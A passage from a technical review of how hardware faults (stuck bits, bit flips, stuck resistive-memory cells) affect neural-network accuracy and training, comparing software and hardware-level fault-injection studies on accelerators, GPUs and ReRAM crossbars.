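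A stuck sign bit in m would be much harder to notice. If it sticks at 1, m is always negative, and the optimizer raises the weight at every step whatever the gradient. If the gradient has a constant positive value G, the weight should fall, but m settles at −0.053G and the weight rises by about 5% of the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, this adds up to 0.05 over 10,000 steps, which is as large as many weights. A flip of the same bit would push the weight the wrong way for a few dozen steps at most. The rest of the network could perhaps adjust to one drifting weight, but finding out would take an experiment.

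## Simulations of the chip that runs the network

Researchers simulate the chip as well as the network to find out which wrong values a hardware fault produces. Changing one weight in the network seldom reproduces the effect of a hardware fault, because many weights pass through the same registers and multipliers. Other faults occur in the control logic, which moves the data around and does not correspond to any number in the network.

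### One stuck bit in a small systolic array

A systolic array is a grid of processing elements, each with a multiplier, an adder and a few registers. In the weight-stationary version, each element first loads one weight. The inputs then move along the rows from left to right. Every element multiplies each input it receives by its weight, adds the product to a partial sum from the element above, and passes the new sum down. Each column produces one output at the bottom.

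Suppose the array has two rows and two columns, and the layer has four inputs and four outputs. The layer has 16 weights but the array holds only four, so the machine splits the weights into four tiles and loads them one after another. Suppose also that bit 25 of the top-left weight register is stuck at 1. A float32 weight with a magnitude from 1/128 up to 1/8 has a 0 in that position, so the fault multiplies it by 16. A weight from 1/8 up to 2 already has a 1 there and doesn't change.

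| Tile | Weight in the faulty register | Weight the multiplier uses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 (from x₁ to y₁) | 0.8 | 0.75x₁ in y₁ |
| 2 | 0.3 (from x₁ to y₃) | 0.3 | None |
| 3 | −0.1 (from x₃ to y₁) | −1.6 | −1.5x₃ in y₁ |
| 4 | 0.02 (from x₃ to y₃) | 0.32 | 0.3x₃ in y₃ |

The stuck bit changes three of the 16 weights. Outputs y₂ and y₄ are always correct because the right-hand column calculates them. If x₁ is 2 and x₃ is 1, the two errors in y₁ cancel and only y₃ is wrong.

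In a realistic array the fault reaches many more weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs fills a 128 × 128 array 1,024 times, so one bad register handles 1,024 of the layer's weights. A program can imitate this by applying the stuck bit to all 1,024, but it needs the size of the array and the order in which the chip loads the tiles.

A stuck wire causes a different pattern of errors. As Ait Alama and colleagues explain, a fault in a horizontal wire gives the wrong input to every element further right in that row. A fault in a vertical wire corrupts the partial sum, which contains more products the further down the column the fault is.

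### How far one flipped bit spreads

Transient faults also spread through reuse, though for a shorter time. In *FIdelity* (2020), He, Balaprakash and Li studied this spread in NVDLA, an accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. For each group of flip-flops, which are small circuits that each store one bit between clock cycles, they calculated a reuse factor, the largest number of layer outputs that one flip can corrupt.

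The simulated version of NVDLA has 16 units that multiply and add in parallel. Each input goes to all 16 units, so a bit flip in an input just before the multipliers corrupts 16 outputs. A weight stays at one unit for up to 16 cycles and affects one output per cycle, so a flip partway through corrupts only the outputs computed from then on.

| What the flip-flops hold | Share of all flip-flops | What one flip corrupts |
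|---|---|---|
| Inputs on the way to the on-chip buffer | 2.5% | Every output that uses the input |
| Weights on the way to the on-chip buffer | 4.8% | Every output that uses the weight |
| Inputs after the buffer | 16.2% | 16 outputs |
| Weights after the buffer | 21.6% | Up to 16 outputs |
| Partial sums and outputs | 37.9% | One output |
| Local control signals | 5.7% | One output |
| Global control signals | 11.3% | Much of the layer, or the whole run |

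The usual software experiment, in which a wrong weight affects every output that depends on it, matches only the 4.8% in the second row.

He and colleagues checked these rules with 60,000 injections in a register-transfer-level simulation, 10,000 for each of six layers. About 83% of the flips had no effect on the layer's output. In the 8,262 cases where a flip in the data changed the output, the rules predicted exactly which outputs would be wrong and their values. For 138 faults in local control, they correctly predicted which output would be wrong but not its value, which the software version replaces with a random number. The rules count every fault in active global control as a failure, although about 9.5% of those faults were harmless.

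The rules allowed the group to run 46 million injections in software on five networks. They calculated that unprotected flip-flops would cause 9.5 failures per billion hours in the object detector YOLO. The strictest road-vehicle standard allows 10 for the whole chipset, and the group allots 0.2 of that to the flip-flops based on their area. Global control was the largest source of failures, but three image classifiers would have exceeded 0.2 even without those failures. Flipping single bits in the network's values, as simpler tools do, gave failure rates up to 25 times too low.

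The size of the error mattered a great deal here too. When a fault changed a single output by more than 100, the network's answer was wrong in over 45% of cases, compared with under 4% for smaller changes. Li, Hari and colleagues, in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (2025), report much the same from an earlier set of experiments on a simulated accelerator. Their worst faults were flips from 0 to 1 in high exponent bits, as the format arithmetic predicts. The number format also made more difference than the choice of network. A 32-bit format with 21 integer bits produced 260 times as many wrong answers as one with 5. (The article calls these exponent bits in one place, but both formats are fixed-point.)

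Li and colleagues also compiled results from their own experiments and from later studies of image networks. Across these results, about 0.1% to 1.6% of low-level transient errors reached the network's final output. The studies injected faults at different levels, some in flip-flops and memories and some directly in layer outputs, so the range is a poor guide to any particular chip.

### Some values are more exposed than others

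Software injectors commonly treat every weight and layer output as equally likely to be hit. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Thales*, point out that a particle is more likely to hit a value that spends longer in the flip-flops. If all flip-flops are equally sensitive, the probability that a fault hits a particular value is the product of three things:

- the share of the running time that its layer takes
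- the share of flip-flops that hold its type of value (input, weight or output)
- one divided by the number of values of that type in the layer

Suppose a convolutional layer has 500 weights and takes 60% of the time, while a fully connected layer has 50,000 weights and takes 5%. A fault is then 1,200 times as likely to hit a given convolutional weight as a given fully connected one. In YOLOv3, the likelihoods for a weight in the first convolutional layer and one in the twelfth differed by a factor of 60.

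The researchers multiply each probability by the network's accuracy after that fault and add the results to get the expected accuracy after one random fault. To check the probabilities, they simulated flipping each bit in each flip-flop in each clock cycle for one convolutional layer on a 32 × 32 array, which took 2.6 billion simulations. On two complete networks, with only 20 images, their accuracy estimates were within 0.7% and 1.6% of the simulated values.

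For AlexNet on NVDLA, the method gives an accuracy loss of 11.4% per fault, compared with 0.7% for the usual software method. For YOLOv3, the losses are 8.2% and 1.2%, respectively.

Nearly all of that gap comes from global control. These flip-flops make up 11.3% of the chip's total, and *Thales* generally counts a fault in them as a crash with zero accuracy, so a loss of roughly this size follows almost directly from that assumption. When *Thales* left out global control, accuracy after a fault was slightly higher than the software method estimated, because a flipped weight in the chip usually reaches only some of the outputs that depend on it. The common tools therefore underestimate the loss if a crash counts as a wrong answer, but for silent errors in the data they seem, if anything, to overestimate it slightly.

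### Opposite errors in the software estimates

A newer study, *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026), found that software injection exaggerates the danger of faults. Its method runs most of a network in PyTorch and sends only the tile with the fault to a register-transfer-level simulation of the array, which is 6% slower than injecting in software. The study tested ten image classifiers with INT8 weights on an 8 × 8 array, using nearly 42 million faults in total. On average, 0.55% of the hardware faults changed the top answer, compared with 2.98% of the software faults.

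This result conflicts less with the one from *FIdelity* than it appears to, because Tonetto and colleagues simulated only the grid of multipliers. They left out the chip's main controller and memory system, and with them the faults that dominate the failure rate of NVDLA. The remaining faults were mostly in data, and the hardware masks many of those. For example, a wrong weight has no effect when it is multiplied by an input of 0.

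The grid has its own control signals. One marks an element's input as valid. If it flips to 0, the element skips one multiplication. Another makes the elements pass their stored sums down the column, which should happen only before and after the calculation. If this signal flips to 1 during the calculation, the element replaces its own sum with the one from the element above. The signal then travels down the column and does the same to every element below, an effect that no change to a single weight would reproduce. A fault near the top of a column is therefore the most harmful.

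Control faults don't always crash the chip. In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) simulated more than two million faults in this commercial accelerator for each of three networks and looked only at silent errors. The blocks that direct the flow of data and decode the compressed weights were generally among the most sensitive. Every block looked less reliable when they included brief voltage pulses in the logic between flip-flops, which most earlier studies ignore. These pulses do harm only if a flip-flop captures them.

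### Where rankings agree and where they reverse

Software injection that gives the wrong failure rates might still be useful if it ranks networks and protections correctly. The results of Tonetto and colleagues are fairly encouraging for networks. The rank correlation between their software and hardware results is about 0.83 across the ten networks, and the same version of ResNeXt is the safest in both. However, two vision transformers appear three to four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2 in the software results, but are slightly less vulnerable than it in the hardware simulation.

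*On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems* (Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a real chip instead of a simulation. The chip is an FPGA, whose circuits depend on the contents of a configuration memory. A flipped bit in that memory changes the circuit until the configuration is reloaded, so a soft error there acts like a permanent defect. The paper compares 5,000 such flips for each of 14 image classifiers with single-bit faults in weights and layer outputs in software. The networks' order of resilience in software does not hold at all on the chip.

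| Effect on 500 test images | Configuration flip | Weight flip | Stuck bit in a layer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change at all | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Only the confidence changes | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| Up to 10% of answers change | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| More than 10% of answers change | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| The device hangs | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

Some networks were much more robust than others in software, but all 14 responded in about the same way on the chip, presumably because they all ran on the same damaged circuits. Choosing a network that is robust in software would therefore not help much against this kind of fault.

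Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software injection underestimates the impact of faults. This is true among faults with a visible effect, where about 47% of those on the chip changed more than a tenth of the answers, compared with 25.22% for weights. Per injected fault, however, weight flips did serious damage almost four times as often as faults on the chip. That 25.22% is also surprisingly high for float32, where usually only one bit in 32 is dangerous. The injector may have hit normalization parameters disproportionately often. The chip also used INT8 while the software used float32, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the number format from that of the injection method.

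Protection methods are harder to rank than networks. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions* (2024), Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues tested three protection methods that limit the size of layer outputs. In one experiment they flipped bits in the weights. In the other they altered a graphics processor's instructions so that one bit in a register or arithmetic unit stayed stuck. To make the two experiments comparable, they counted how often the stuck bit changed a value and flipped weight bits at a similar rate.

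These are the accuracies at a bit error rate of around 10⁻⁵:

| Network and fault | No protection | Adaptive Clipper | Swap ReLU6 | Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, weights | 75.5% | 95.0% | 76.4% | 93.5% |
| LeNet-5, arithmetic unit | 86.2% | 91.6% | 90.5% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-18, weights | 30.7% | 41.3% | 30.6% | 43.9% |
| ResNet-18, arithmetic unit | 67.3% | 50.4% | 71.7% | 42.5% |

For LeNet-5, Adaptive Clipper ranks first in both experiments. For ResNet-18, Ranger drops from first in one experiment to last in the other, while Swap ReLU6 rises from last to first. Ranger unexpectedly does worse than no protection, even though it only limits values outside their normal range. Part of the reversal may come from which faults happened to fall into each group. For MobileNetV2, the paper's discussion and conclusion contradict each other about which method is best, so it's safer to say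 that the order changes than to recommend a method.

Stuck bits in registers also caused crashes in up to 47.5% of cases, often because the register held a memory address, whereas weight flips never caused any.

### Stuck bits by position and by layer

Ait Alama and colleagues give the most detailed results by bit position for permanent faults in a systolic array. Their simulator reproduces how data moves through the array but not the circuit design. The worst fault, described earlier, was a top exponent bit stuck at 1 in a partial-sum wire. Faults in weight registers did much less harm, because each register contributes only one product to a sum. A stuck sign bit had minimal impact in the weight registers and in the wires that carry inputs. Stuck fraction bits increased the error by less than 1% on average everywhere except in the partial-sum wires.

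The large image networks tolerated most stuck bits better than the small ones. The exception was the top exponent bit stuck at 1, which hurt AlexNet and VGG16 more than LeNet. Each network had a different array size, from 8 × 8 to 256 × 256, so the effect of the network can't be separated from that of the array.

How long a fault lasts affects which layers are most vulnerable to it. Salami, Unsal and Cristal (2018) simulated an accelerator for a network with about 1.5 million weights in 16-bit fixed point in *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators*. Permanent faults did the most harm in the early layers and transient faults in the late ones. The early layers are the largest, with the first accounting for 54% of all multiplications and the last for less than 0.1%, so a stuck bit can affect far more multiplications in the first layer. A transient fault lasts one cycle whichever layer it hits,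 and an error near the output passes through fewer functions that might suppress it.

An injector that changes one weight at a time would not reveal this reversal or the effect of the number of processing elements. When Salami and colleagues raised that number from 64 to 1,024, permanent faults did less harm because each element handled a sixteenth as many products, while transient faults did as much harm as before.

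Stuck-at-1 faults were worse than stuck-at-0 faults here too, but for a simpler reason than in float32. The registers held 6.5 times as many 0s as 1s, so a bit stuck at 0 usually matched the correct value.

The chip can be simulated once and the results reused in software. In *Reliability analysis of deep learning accelerators via software-level fault injection*, Sadati Seyedmahaleh (2025) built one such tool for permanent faults in systolic arrays and a second tool, based on beam tests, for transient faults.

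### Error signatures from the design of the H100

The largest study of this kind, *LLM-PRISM*, covers training. Tyagi and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, had access to the design of the H100, a graphics processor widely used to train language models. Simulating a full training run at this level of detail would take far too long, so they simulated only the units that training uses most (multiply-add units, tensor cores, register files, caches and other SRAM) and fed them data recorded from real training.

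They injected one stuck-at fault at a time, with more faults in units that take up more of the chip. For each one they recorded an error signature: which bits were wrong, by how much the values changed and how the wrong values were arranged. They collected more than 6,000 signatures, and describe three:

- A stuck bit in a tensor core, which multiplies small matrices, left patches of 3 × 3 wrong values, all with the same bit flipped.
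- A stuck output bit in a multiply-add unit left most results correct but made a few of them wildly wrong.
- A fault in a cache line corrupted an entire row of a matrix, mostly in the high-order bits.

Independent random flips would be very unlikely to produce any of these patterns. The group then discarded the faults that the chip masked, corrected or reported, and used only those that silently changed a value.

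The second half of the method is ordinary software injection. The program treats one of 16 H100s as faulty from a chosen training step onwards. At each later step, it corrupts a value with probability r, the activation rate. An r of 1 represents a hard stuck-at defect, and a small r represents an intermittent one. The program picks a random layer, a random tile and one of three calculations: the layer's outputs, the gradients that the layer passes back to earlier layers, or the gradients of its weights. It then applies a bit pattern based on the signatures.

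This probably understates the effect of a hard defect. Even at r = 1, the program as described corrupts one tile in one layer per step, whereas a stuck bit in a real multiplier could act thousands of times per step, in every layer. The program also draws a new bit pattern each time, while a real defect would tend to repeat the same one, and random errors cancel more easily than repeated ones. All the signatures come from stuck-at faults, so the method models a circuit that is sometimes too slow as an intermittent stuck bit.

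### Four ways for training to go wrong

The group trained two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, from scratch. They completed 7,664 runs with faults. They measured the result by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Without faults it was 28.54 for the smaller model. Runs that went wrong did so in four ways:

| Failure mode | What happens to the loss | NaN in the loss |
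|---|---|---|
| Spike-and-recover | It jumps now and then but returns to normal | Rarely |
| Spike-and-degrade | It keeps rising | Often |
| Silent degradation | It settles above the normal level | Never |
| Gradual drift | It looks normal, but the weights differ from those of a fault-free run | Never |

A standard safeguard accounts for the difference between the first two modes. When the loss becomes NaN, the program skips that update and halves the factor by which it multiplies the loss. Training loses only one step to an occasional NaN, but if NaNs come too often, the program skips so many updates that the model stops learning.

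Gradual drift is the hardest to interpret, because a growing distance from the weights of a fault-free run doesn't by itself prove damage. This distance kept growing in every run with a fault, but it would also grow between two fault-free runs with tiny differences in rounding, and the final perplexity of fault-free runs already varied by up to 1%. Tests on the larger model give better evidence of damage. Models in the spike-and-recover and gradual-drift groups had nearly normal perplexity but scored lower on questions about children's books and about what pronouns refer to.

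Activation rates up to 0.01 made no measurable difference to perplexity. Damage appeared at rates of 0.05 and above, but not in most runs. At r = 1 in FP16, the median perplexity was 28.58, which is practically normal, but one run in 20 ended at 192 or worse. Faults did more harm when they began at step 2,571 than at step 5,142 or 7,713. The group attributes this to the instability of early training, though a fault that begins earlier also has more time to affect the network.

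Which calculation the fault hit mattered more than the NaN safeguard. Faults in weight gradients did little harm, while faults in layer outputs or in the gradients passed back caused crash rates of about 60% at comparable activation rates. The group attributes this to the 16 processors averaging their weight gradients, which dilutes an error from one of them, whereas the other two kinds of error act before the averaging. But when each processor works on its own data, those errors also reach the shared weights only through the averaged gradients. How far the errors spread may be a better explanation. A wrong layer output enters every later layer and alters the gradients of many weights, while a wrong weight gradient affects only the weights in one tile.

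### Which number format is safest

The results for the smaller GPT-2 differ clearly by format. "Changed" means the final perplexity differed from the normal value by more than 1%, and "crashed" means the run produced no valid perplexity.

| Format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed | Factor for a flip of the top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% | 2¹⁶ |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 2¹²⁸ |
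| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% | 2⁸ or 2¹⁶ |

*LLM-PRISM* attributes the rising crash rate to a narrower range of values, which makes a faulty number more likely to overflow. This can't explain the increase from FP16 to BF16, because BF16 has a wider range than FP16. The paper describes BF16's range as narrower than FP16's in this argument, but elsewhere correctly describes it as the same as float32's.

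The size of the change a flip causes explains that step better. In FP16 the faulty value may damage a model without stopping it, whereas in BF16 it usually overflows as soon as a layer squares it. This fits the higher crash rate in BF16 and the larger share of models in FP16 that keep running but are damaged. The explanation also fits one network in Li and colleagues' data, where 1.6% of faults reached the output in float32 and 0.3% in FP16, although the two formats were nearly equal for AlexNet.

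The same reasoning fails for FP8, which has the smallest factors and the most crashes. One possible cause is rescaling. FP8 training programs often keep layer outputs in BF16 and rescale each tensor so that its largest value fits into FP8. If a fault makes one BF16 value enormous, the rescaling would push all the others to zero. Nobody has tested whether this happened here.

The group nevertheless ranks FP8 as the most resilient format, then BF16, then FP16. Their ranking uses the spread of the final perplexities, so it leaves out the 41.9% of FP8 runs that crashed and had no final perplexity. Ranking the formats by the share of runs that finished unharmed reverses the order. The choice of ranking depends on which kind of failure is worse for the team. A team can restart a crashed run from a saved copy, but it may never notice that a model is slightly worse. If unnoticed damage is the main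 concern, FP8 has an advantage, because only one in 200 of its runs finished with a damaged model, compared with one in nine for FP16.

The NaN safeguard let many FP16 runs recover instead of crashing, but it doesn't remove this risk. Some of the FP16 runs that didn't crash still ended with a perplexity several times the normal value.

These percentages depend on the group's chosen mix of activation rates, which it based on published reliability reports. It did not measure how often real defects activate, so "72.3% unchanged" is not the chance that a real defect would be harmless. The models are also tiny by current standards, and each run had a single defect on one of 16 processors. In a cluster of thousands, averaging would dilute a finite error from one processor much further, but a NaN would still make the average NaN.

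## Stuck cells in resistive-memory hardware

All the chips described so far store weights as bits and multiply them in separate circuits. Resistive memory, also called ReRAM, RRAM or memristor memory, can instead store a weight as the electrical conductance of a cell and multiply by passing a current through it. A stuck cell freezes a whole weight or one slice of it. Unlike in float32, the error can't be enormous, but it depends heavily on whether the cell sticks at high or low conductance.

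### Weights stored as conductances

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory cell at every crossing. A voltage V on a row drives a current V × G through a cell of conductance G, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up in the column's wire:

I = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + … + VₙGₙ

This is the weighted sum that a unit in a neural network needs, and the grid computes it without moving the weights.

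Most resistive-memory cells consist of a thin metal oxide between two electrodes. A strong first pulse, called forming, creates a conducting filament through the oxide. Later pulses break the filament to lower the conductance or rebuild it to raise the conductance. According to *Locally rewritable codes for resistive memories* (2016), a cell can stick at high conductance when its filament grows too wide, and at low conductance when a pulse breaks the filament beyond repair.

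A conductance can't be negative, so designers usually store a signed weight as the difference between two cells, G⁺ and G⁻. Xiong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-tolerance Mapping of Spiking Neural Networks to RRAM-based Neuromorphic Hardware*, use cells whose conductance ranges from 10 to 333 microsiemens (µS). If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, a pair of such cells represents the weight 0.5 × (G⁺ − G⁻)/323. For a weight of 0.05, the chip can set G⁺ to 42 µS and leave G⁻ at 10 µS:

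| Fault | G⁺ | G⁻ | Weight | Best weight after resetting the other cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 10 | 0.05 | – |
| G⁺ stuck high | 333 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| G⁺ stuck low | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| G⁻ stuck high | 42 | 333 | −0.45 | 0 |
| G⁻ stuck low | 42 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The worst error here is half a unit, far less than a stuck top exponent bit can cause in float32. Stuck-low faults do little harm because most weights are small and their cells are already near the low end.

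The last column follows a suggestion in *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) to reprogram the working cell of the pair. If G⁺ sticks at 333 µS, setting G⁻ to 301 µS restores the weight exactly. If G⁻ sticks high, restoring the weight would require G⁺ to exceed its maximum, so the best available weight is 0. A float32 weight can't be corrected this way because it has no second cell.

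Some designs divide each weight among several cells. In Dhingra, Ogbogu and colleagues' *FARe* (2024), a 16-bit fixed-point weight occupies eight cells of two bits each. A stuck cell can shift the weight by up to three quarters of its range if it holds the two most significant bits, but by at most three steps out of 65,536 if it holds the two least significant bits.

### Which faults are more common

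Labels for these faults differ between papers. *Online Soft Error Tolerance in ReRAM Crossbars for Deep Learning Accelerators* (2024) uses "stuck-at-0" to mean high resistance, and therefore low conductance, while *CRAFT* and Xiong and colleagues use it to mean low resistance. In this section, "stuck high" and "stuck low" refer to conductance.

The confusion matters because the two faults do very different amounts of harm. Xiong and colleagues simulated a small spiking network that recognizes handwritten digits with 92.86% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 66.90% with 0.8% of the network's cells stuck high, but only to 91.18% with 10% stuck low.

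Many simulations take their fault ratio from measurements in *RRAM Defect Modeling and Failure Analysis Based on March Test* (Chen, Shih and colleagues, 2015). The measurements came from a "first-cut" 4-megabit hafnium-oxide chip, tested when low manufacturing yield was still a major problem. *Zero-Space Cost Fault Tolerance for Transformer-based Language Models on ReRAM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites this paper for a widely used ratio of 1.75 stuck-low to 9.04 stuck-high faults. These figures look like percentages of all cells, which would mean that nearly 11% were stuck.

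Dhingra and colleagues cite the same paper for a ratio of nine faults that lower a stored value to one that raises it. Xiong and colleagues use four stuck-low faults to one stuck-high fault, also based on earlier work. The harmful faults, which raise the stored value, therefore make up 84% of the faults in the first simulation, 10% in Dhingra's and 20% in Xiong's. The 84% and 10% figures can't both be right for the same chip, and the reversed labels are a likely cause.

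The choice of ratio can change how many faults a network appears to tolerate. Li, Huang and colleagues simulated faults in the language model BERT, storing each bit of a weight in its own cell. More than 99% of the weights were below half the layer's maximum, so their top bit was 0 and a stuck-high cell there was almost always harmful. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the score fell from about 91 at a failure rate of 0.01% to 78 at 0.05% and 38 at 0.1%. With the ratio in *FARe*, the failure rate would need to be about eight times as high to produce the same number of stuck-high cells.

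### Do the old rates still hold?

The chip tested by Chen and colleagues is now at least 12 years old, and newer measurements vary enormously:

| Array | Cells tested | Faulty cells |
|---|---|---|
| Hafnium-oxide test chip, 2015 | 4 million | Nearly 11%, if the reused figures are percentages |
| 28-nanometre test chip, 2022 | 2 million | About 0.001% after 500,000 switching cycles |
| One block of a research chip, 2024 | 625 | 4.3%, all stuck high |

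The very low rate comes from *Endurance of 2 Mbit Based BEOL Integrated ReRAM* (Kopperberg, Wiefels and colleagues, 2022), a study with researchers from the chip maker Infineon. At most 22 cells failed to return to low conductance in any one cycle. The failures were not primarily permanent. When the researchers changed the programming settings to provoke more of them, cells typically recovered within several cycles, and some kept alternating between working and failing. In digital chips, such faults are called intermittent.

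Kopperberg and colleagues explain the failures by how the voltage divides between the cell and the circuit around it. The cell receives the share

R_cell / (R_cell + R_circuit)

where R is resistance. If an earlier pulse leaves R_cell too low, the cell gets too little voltage to break its filament. In their example, a drop in R_cell from 3,500 to 2,500 ohms costs the cell about 0.2 volts. Since a loss of 0.1 volts can make switching ten times slower, the cell would need about 100 times as long, and the pulse ends before it switches.

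*Layer Ensemble Averaging for Improving Memristor-Based Artificial Neural Network Performance* (Yousuf, Hoskins and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip with 20,000 cells in blocks of 25 × 25. In one block, 27 of the 625 cells (4.3%) could not be programmed. *A comprehensive review of advanced trends* mentions a 64 × 64 array with a yield of 99%.

Part of the difference comes from what each test requires. The Infineon cells only had to end up on the correct side of a threshold, while the NIST cells had to reach one of four conductances to within 17 µS, so a cell that can store a bit may not be precise enough to store a weight.

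So a rate of 11% is a poor default for a commercially developed chip, although a few percent is still realistic for a research array. Simulations often use much higher rates. *XBTorch* (2026) tests up to 20% stuck cells. At 20%, accuracy falls below 40% unless the chip stores extra copies of the weights. *STAR* tests some networks with up to 90%. Dhingra and colleagues stop at 5%, arguing that a manufacturer would discard anything worse.

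### Stuck gates in binary networks

Resistive cells can also form logic gates. This suits binary networks, in which every weight and input is +1 or −1. Multiplying two of these values takes only an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two input bits are equal. The network then adds up the results.

*Fault Injection in Native Logic-in-Memory Computation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Staudigl, Fetz and colleagues, 2023) simulated faults in memristor logic gates, assuming four memristors per gate and repeating each experiment 100 times. In a binary LeNet with 97.62% accuracy, stuck-at faults did more harm than bit flips at the same injection rate, whichever layer they hit. Tests on nine larger image classifiers gave the same general result.

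This is surprising, because many stuck outputs are masked, while a flipped output is always wrong. The paper associates stuck-at faults with permanent wear and flips with passing disturbances. That difference doesn't fully explain the result, because the simulator draws both kinds of fault in advance and reuses them throughout the run.

A likelier explanation is that stuck outputs can push a sum in one direction. Suppose a unit adds 100 gate outputs. For one image, 55 are +1 and 45 are −1, so the sum is 10. For another image the numbers are reversed and the sum is −10. If 20 typical gates fail, the average results are:

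| Fault in 20 gates | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −10 |
| Outputs flipped | 6 | −6 |
| All stuck at +1 | 28 | 12 |
| Half stuck at +1, half at −1 | 8 | −8 |

Flips shrink the difference between the two images' sums but preserve the sign of each. Gates stuck at +1 make both sums positive, so the unit can no longer distinguish the images. Gates stuck at evenly mixed values do less harm than flips. The result therefore probably depends on how the stuck values are distributed, which Staudigl and colleagues did not test separately.

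Fault duration still matters on a real chip, which reuses the same gates for many operations. When the simulated flips occurred only once every four operations, accuracy returned to about its normal level. Faulty columns did more harm than faulty rows. Staudigl and colleagues attribute this to the gates working in parallel along columns, but in a 40 × 10 crossbar a column also has four times as many cells as a row.

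### Pruned and adversarially trained networks

In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (August 2026), Dangarikar and Merkel tested whether two common techniques, pruning and adversarial training, make a network more fragile. Pruning removes the smallest weights to save memory. Adversarial training also trains the network to correctly classify images that an attacker has subtly altered.

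Dangarikar and Merkel trained a small digit classifier, pruned up to 80% of its weights and retrained it. They then simulated stuck-at-zero faults by setting a growing share of the remaining weights to 0. Adversarially trained networks lost accuracy sooner than ordinary ones, with a clear gap once more than 20% of the weights were faulty. They suggest that adversarial training produces a decision boundary that weight faults disturb more easily, but they did not test this explanation.

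Pruning had no consistent effect on the adversarially trained networks. These are the accuracies on unaltered images, with the standard deviation over five runs:

| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% faulty | 80% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.35% | 70.41 ± 31.10% | 11.80% |
| 40% | 98.32% | 93.60 ± 1.36% | 12.81% |
| 80% | 98.33% | 72.36 ± 16.96% | 12.54% |

Moderate pruning seems to give better results in the middle column, but five runs are too few to show this. The unpruned average alone has a standard error of about 14 points, so a 23-point gap could be chance.

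The experiment also covers only weights stuck at 0, the milder kind of fault. This fault has no effect on a pruned weight, which is already 0. But if the chip still stores the pruned weight as a pair of cells and one of them sticks high, the weight jumps to the largest value in the layer. Pruning could therefore perform considerably worse in a test with stuck-high cells.

Dangarikar and Merkel added the faults after training. *State-Dependent Memristor Dynamics for Device-Informed Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) compared faults added after training with faults present throughout, with 10% and 30% of the connections in one layer stuck. Accuracy fell much further when the faults appeared after training, presumably because the working cells can learn to compensate for faults that are present during training.

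Later retraining can also help, though not reliably. In *STAR*, an image classifier had 87% accuracy before 9% of its cells were stuck. Because each weight uses two cells, this affected about 17% of the weights. Ordinary retraining brought accuracy to only 33% on average, and results varied widely between runs. When the retraining also pushed each layer's outputs towards their pre-fault averages, accuracy reached 76%.

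### Noise, drift and clusters

A pure stuck-at model can underestimate how much accuracy a network loses on real hardware, as an experiment by Yousuf and colleagues shows. They stored several copies of a small network's weights and ignored any row of cells that contained a stuck cell. In a simulation where the other cells were perfect, one good copy of each row was enough to match the software's accuracy, even with 35% of the cells stuck. On the physical chip, one good copy gave lower accuracy than a simple linear classifier, and the network needed the average of three good copies to come within 1% of the software's accuracy.

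The main difference was programming variation. The chip accepts a cell as correctly programmed if its conductance is within 17 µS of the target, but neighbouring targets are only 33 µS apart, so their ranges touch. Read noise adds an error that changes with every measurement. These small errors affect every working cell, whereas stuck-at faults affect only a few cells.

Some cells stick at conductances between the two ends of the range. *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer* (2023) reports measurements on five small titanium-oxide crossbars with 320 cells in total. The conductances of the stuck cells varied, much more widely among those stuck high than among those stuck low. *Resistive Neural Hardware Accelerators* (2021) also describes cells stuck at intermediate conductances.

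Conductance can drift in cells that still work. *Characterization and Mitigation of ADC Noise by Reference Tuning in RRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory* (2025) explains that repeated reading tends to raise the conductance of cells in the low state, while cells in the high state stay fairly stable. A weight could therefore change gradually with use. A stuck-at fault model would either miss this drift or represent it as a sudden jump to the end of the range.

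Simulations also tend to scatter stuck cells at random. Chen and colleagues traced failure patterns on their chip to short circuits between neighbouring column wires, and *CRAFT* cites measurements in which stuck cells filled whole rows or columns. But Kopperberg and colleagues saw no clusters among their few failures. Dhingra and colleagues compromise by giving some crossbars more faults than others but scattering the faults within each one.

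Clustering of stuck cells can reduce or increase the damage. In *Stuck-at Faults in ReRAM Neuromorphic Circuit Array and their Correction* (2024), stuck-high and stuck-low faults had the same effect when both cells of a pair stuck at the same value, because the difference between the cells was 0 either way. When the two cells stuck at different values, a circular patch of faults covering about a tenth of the pairs reduced accuracy to below 60%.

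Clustering would help a repair method that discards faulty rows. If the 27 stuck cells in the NIST block were scattered at random, only about 8 of its 25 rows would be free of them. If the same 27 cells filled one row and part of the next, 23 rows would still be usable.

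## Radiation, low-voltage and pulse tests on real hardware

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher chose which bit to change, which isn't possible in physical tests. Particle beams, low supply voltages and electromagnetic pulses often make several bits fail together, in patterns that follow the layout of the hardware. Some faults also corrupt instructions or settings.

### From a particle beam to a natural error rate

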